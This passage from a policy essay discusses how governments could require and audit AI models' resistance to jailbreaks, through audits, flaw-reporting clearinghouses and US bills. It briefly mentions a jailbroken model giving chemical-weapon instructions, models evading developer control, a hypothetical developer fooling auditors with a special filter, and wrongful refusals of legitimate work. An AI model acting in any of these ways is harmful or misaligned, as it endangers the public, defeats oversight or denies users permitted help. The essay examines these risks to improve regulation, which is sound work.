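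Governments could also regulate the companies that run models for other people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting services, businesses that deploy AI and users to secure the systems they control. Such rules could make a hosted copy of an open-weight model safer, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from running the model on private hardware.

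Some downloadable models also get part of their ability from closed models through distillation. Meserole told Congress that distillation transfers the stronger model's capabilities but not its safeguards. If a foreign company then publishes the new model's weights, an American robustness law would be hard to enforce.

A robustness requirement for closed models can therefore limit access only to abilities that open-weight models lack. This may still be very valuable when a new closed model is the first to have a dangerous ability, but the benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up. A regulator would need to focus on the newest abilities and stop requiring developers to block help that is available to everyone.

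### Blocking the wrong people

Strict safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. When malicious requests are this rare, even a fairly accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones.

The rule could limit wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks. China's standard already does this for political questions, with a suggested maximum refusal rate of 5%. A regulator would have to choose the harmless test questions carefully, because a limit measured only with questions about recipes and holiday plans would not protect biologists or security testers from wrongful refusals.

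Vetted access would help those professionals. Meserole cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as examples, which let selected security specialists use abilities that other customers can't. He also warns that AI-assisted attacks are especially likely to hurt small organisations with weak defences, such as water utilities and local governments. These organisations may be the least able to apply for special access, so a regulator should check who gets it before relying on it to offset the effects of a strict rule.

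### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied how the United States enforces security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electric grid, health records, defence contractors, cloud services and payment cards. They reviewed how each set of rules began, who runs it and how they get companies to comply. They also reviewed published research and, in early 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

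They concluded that these schemes work less well when any of four elements is weak:

1. Leadership and capacity: someone with the authority, money and expertise to run the scheme.
2. Security requirements: clear expectations for what companies must protect and how.
3. Verification: audits, inspections, reports or automated checks.
4. Enforcement: penalties, the loss of a benefit or public disclosure of failures.

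The first element goes beyond a legal duty, since an agency can have ample legal power but too few people to use it. The clearest example is health-privacy law, where the number of federal investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 investigators at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. The EU's AI Office, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, could face the same shortage.

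A company can also pass verification without meeting the requirement. Some of the automated scanners used to certify payment-card security missed known weaknesses, so businesses with serious unresolved flaws got certificates. FAR.AI's automated checks missed nearly a quarter of successful jailbreaks, which suggests that a regulator should test any automated checks before relying on them.

Two of the reasons that led other industries to adopt binding rules apply to AI. In the electricity industry, one careless utility can destabilise the whole grid. FAR.AI similarly argues that an attacker who fails to jailbreak one company's model can try another's. The people most at risk from a security failure at a chemical plant may live nearby and have no say in what the company spends on security. The victims of an attack planned with a jailbroken model would similarly have no say in what the AI company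 spends.

The history of the grid also suggests how a voluntary scheme can become binding. The industry set up voluntary reliability measures after a major blackout in 1965, but some companies did not fully follow them. The body in charge asked for more authority, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout.

The comparison with nuclear power is weaker because, as Mitch and colleagues note, there is little precedent showing how a security failure at a private AI company could cause great harm to society. Policymakers therefore have to decide how strict to be while they still disagree about the danger.

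The study had too little public data to determine which schemes produce the best security, and it drew on conversations with relatively few current employees of AI companies. It focused on security in general, including theft, and did not work out detailed controls for AI. Its findings are therefore more useful for building a regulator than for setting a pass mark for jailbreak resistance.

### What an auditor could conclude

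Brundage and colleagues describe in more detail how outside verification might work. They want independent experts to check developers' safety and security claims using private information, such as training records, the inner workings of models and interviews with staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | Can anyone do it yet? |
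| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A particular system has the properties the company claims, if the company's information is accurate | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | The company's wider safety practices support its claims, with less reliance on its word | It is a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The same, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | No |
| AAL-4 | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

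Suppose a developer recognised an auditor's account and gave it a stricter filter than ordinary customers get. An AAL-1 auditor who trusted the developer's description might report that the safeguards were excellent. An AAL-2 auditor would have a better chance of discovering the difference, because they would have more internal information. An auditor could also detect this particular trick by buying an ordinary subscription under another name.

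Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. That would suit jailbreak tests, since a new model or filter can invalidate an earlier result.

They also worry about auditors who depend on the companies they audit. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors under standards approved by the government, much as one already oversees the accountants who audit America's listed companies.

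There may not be time to build all this before the audits begin. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Brundage and colleagues had warned that the supply of auditors would have to grow rapidly without a loss of quality. If it doesn't, some companies could meet the deadline with audits that find very little.

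### Nobody has to fix a reported jailbreak

A regulator that tests a model a few times a year will miss many of the jailbreaks that outside researchers find. Those researchers often have nowhere to report them.

Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak for Google's chatbot can click "thumbs down" and label the answer unsafe, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper found no way to describe the method or to learn whether anyone had acted on the report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automatic reply.

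Researchers also take a legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules, and the usual legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports about weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even a jailbreak it has fixed. It is unclear whether a researcher who has signed such an agreement may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

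Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better. Anyone can report without a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may share their findings with other affected companies. However, it doesn't pay for reports and covers only jailbreaks related to hacking.

Companies may have a reason not to want reports of jailbreaks. If a jailbreak later contributes to an injury, a record that the developer knew about it could help the victim prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report may therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that investigates it, even though a safety law should encourage companies to investigate.

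Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports of flaws, grade them on a common scale and notify every affected company and the government at the same time. The researcher who reported a flaw could publish it after a limited period for repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988, and in July 2026 university researchers released a tool that sends it reports of AI flaws.

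A clearinghouse would also make a repair deadline enforceable. A law could give developers two weeks to fix any jailbreak with the highest grade, and assessors would agree much more easily on whether a company had missed a date than on whether its safeguards were "sufficiently robust". The law would still have to define what counts as a fix. A developer can easily block the exact prompt in the report, so the clearinghouse should also try reworded versions before it closes the case.

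### The proposals before Congress

By early December 2026 there were three serious American bills on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act is the oldest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and three members of the House have published a draft of the SAFE AI Act.

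Anthropic's leaked draft is a fourth option. Another is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal modelled on the rules for nuclear materials and dangerous germs.

| Proposal | Who sets the required level? | Who checks? | What can happen to a developer that falls short? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nobody; it has no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
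| MONITOR Act | The government, through licensing | Independent organisations | It can't release a model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, a blocked release or liability for some harm |
| Anthropic's draft | Nobody; the Commerce Department could not set safety standards | Evaluators who certify themselves | A court can block the model |
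| Unsigned framework | Federal agencies, through a hazard scale | Federal examiners inside the company | Civil liability and penalties for hiding or ignoring serious risks |

The imaginary company Alder released a model after forty of fifty jailbreaks got it to help with chemical weapons. Under the FRONTIER Act, an independent organisation could confirm the forty failures, but it would have no federal standard for deciding whether forty was too many. The government could still block the model if it judged the model dangerous.

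The SAFE AI Act could give a clearer answer, because models would have to meet government standards. Alder would fail a standard that limited successful jailbreaks. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stronger rules. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford note that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in January 2027, Alder might not face a binding standard until July 2028.

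Anthropic's draft bill probably wouldn't affect Alder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Chemical weapons are not included, although FAR.AI found that models were easier to jailbreak for chemistry than for biology.

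Even in a case involving a biological weapon, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports a critic's objection that the court would not also be told to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also quotes a lawyer who expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. He credits the draft with good provisions on company security. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

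A month after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for further measures in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. Blocking training could prevent a dangerous model from being built, but a regulator would have to act before anyone could test the finished model's safeguards.

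OpenAI has also moved towards supporting binding rules. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed building a national framework on state laws and strengthening CAISI. By September, the company wanted mandatory testing, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must go through before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The second part of the blueprint argues for adopting agreed safeguards now and strengthening them later. That approach would suit a robustness requirement, which could start by requiring developers to stop the attacks that the best-defended companies already stop.

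The unsigned framework has the most direct way of deciding how much protection a model needs. Government scientists, intelligence agencies and health agencies would sort models into hazard levels within six months, each with its own safeguards. This is partly based on biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stronger protections when they handle more dangerous germs. A developer would know in advance which safeguards its model needed, which Anthropic did not know when the government restricted Fable 5.

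One weakness of the comparison is that a laboratory can identify a germ and look up its level, whereas a model's level would depend on tests that can miss abilities. The framework also leaves open how many attacks each level's safeguards would have to withstand. Its clearest penalties appear in a passage about military and intelligence uses, so it isn't obvious what would happen to a company whose public chatbot fell short.

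US senators have discussed a broader approach, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (September 2026). "Reasonable" would be as hard to judge as the EU's "sufficiently robust" unless a regulator or the courts defined it in more detail.

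### Would the rules just protect big companies?

White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually means an industry has gained control over the rules that govern it, for instance to keep out competitors.

This argument has some merit. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict security rules can favour rich companies and make it harder for small ones to enter the market. If FAR.AI's July minimum had been law, Anthropic and OpenAI would have passed and two of their main rivals would have failed. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports third-party reviews, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups.

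But any useful minimum will fail some developers, and the two that failed, Google and SpaceXAI, are not small. A law could exempt small developers from most duties, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to do by varying duties with a developer's size. The exemption would need a limit, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

Companies can also capture rules by weakening them. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and the advocacy group ARI asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). FAR.AI doesn't sell frontier models, but it tests them and would probably get more work if audits were mandatory. Anyone who proposes a pass mark is likely to have some interest in it, which is a good reason for a public agency to make the final decision and publish its reasons.

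### Making robustness a condition of sale or insurance

Governments could start with their own purchases. Mitch and colleagues outline a programme that would authorise developers for federal use at one of three levels, depending on how sensitive the work is. An outside assessor would check each developer, and the government could withdraw authorisation from any developer that stopped complying.

They expect such a programme to achieve more than industry certification but less than a law for all high-risk developers. It would bind only companies that wanted federal business, and some might not sell to the government if the requirements were too strict. It would also need enough staff. When the existing programme for cloud services fell behind on approvals, some agencies used services it had not approved.

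Hospitals, banks and other large customers could ask for the same test results in their own contracts. A developer that had already paid for the test to win federal work could reuse the results at little cost.

Insurance could work in a similar way. An insurer that had to pay for harm caused by a model would have reason to check how easily people could jailbreak it, and could charge more or refuse cover if it was too easy. For this to happen, companies and insurers need to know whether a policy covers AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to rule on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that want public contracts to carry explicit AI cover.

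Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are very few for catastrophes involving AI. They would also have little reason to care about robustness unless developers were legally responsible for the damage. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That might cover harm by an agent hijacked through prompt injection, but probably not an attack that a criminal carried out in person after jailbreaking a chatbot for advice.
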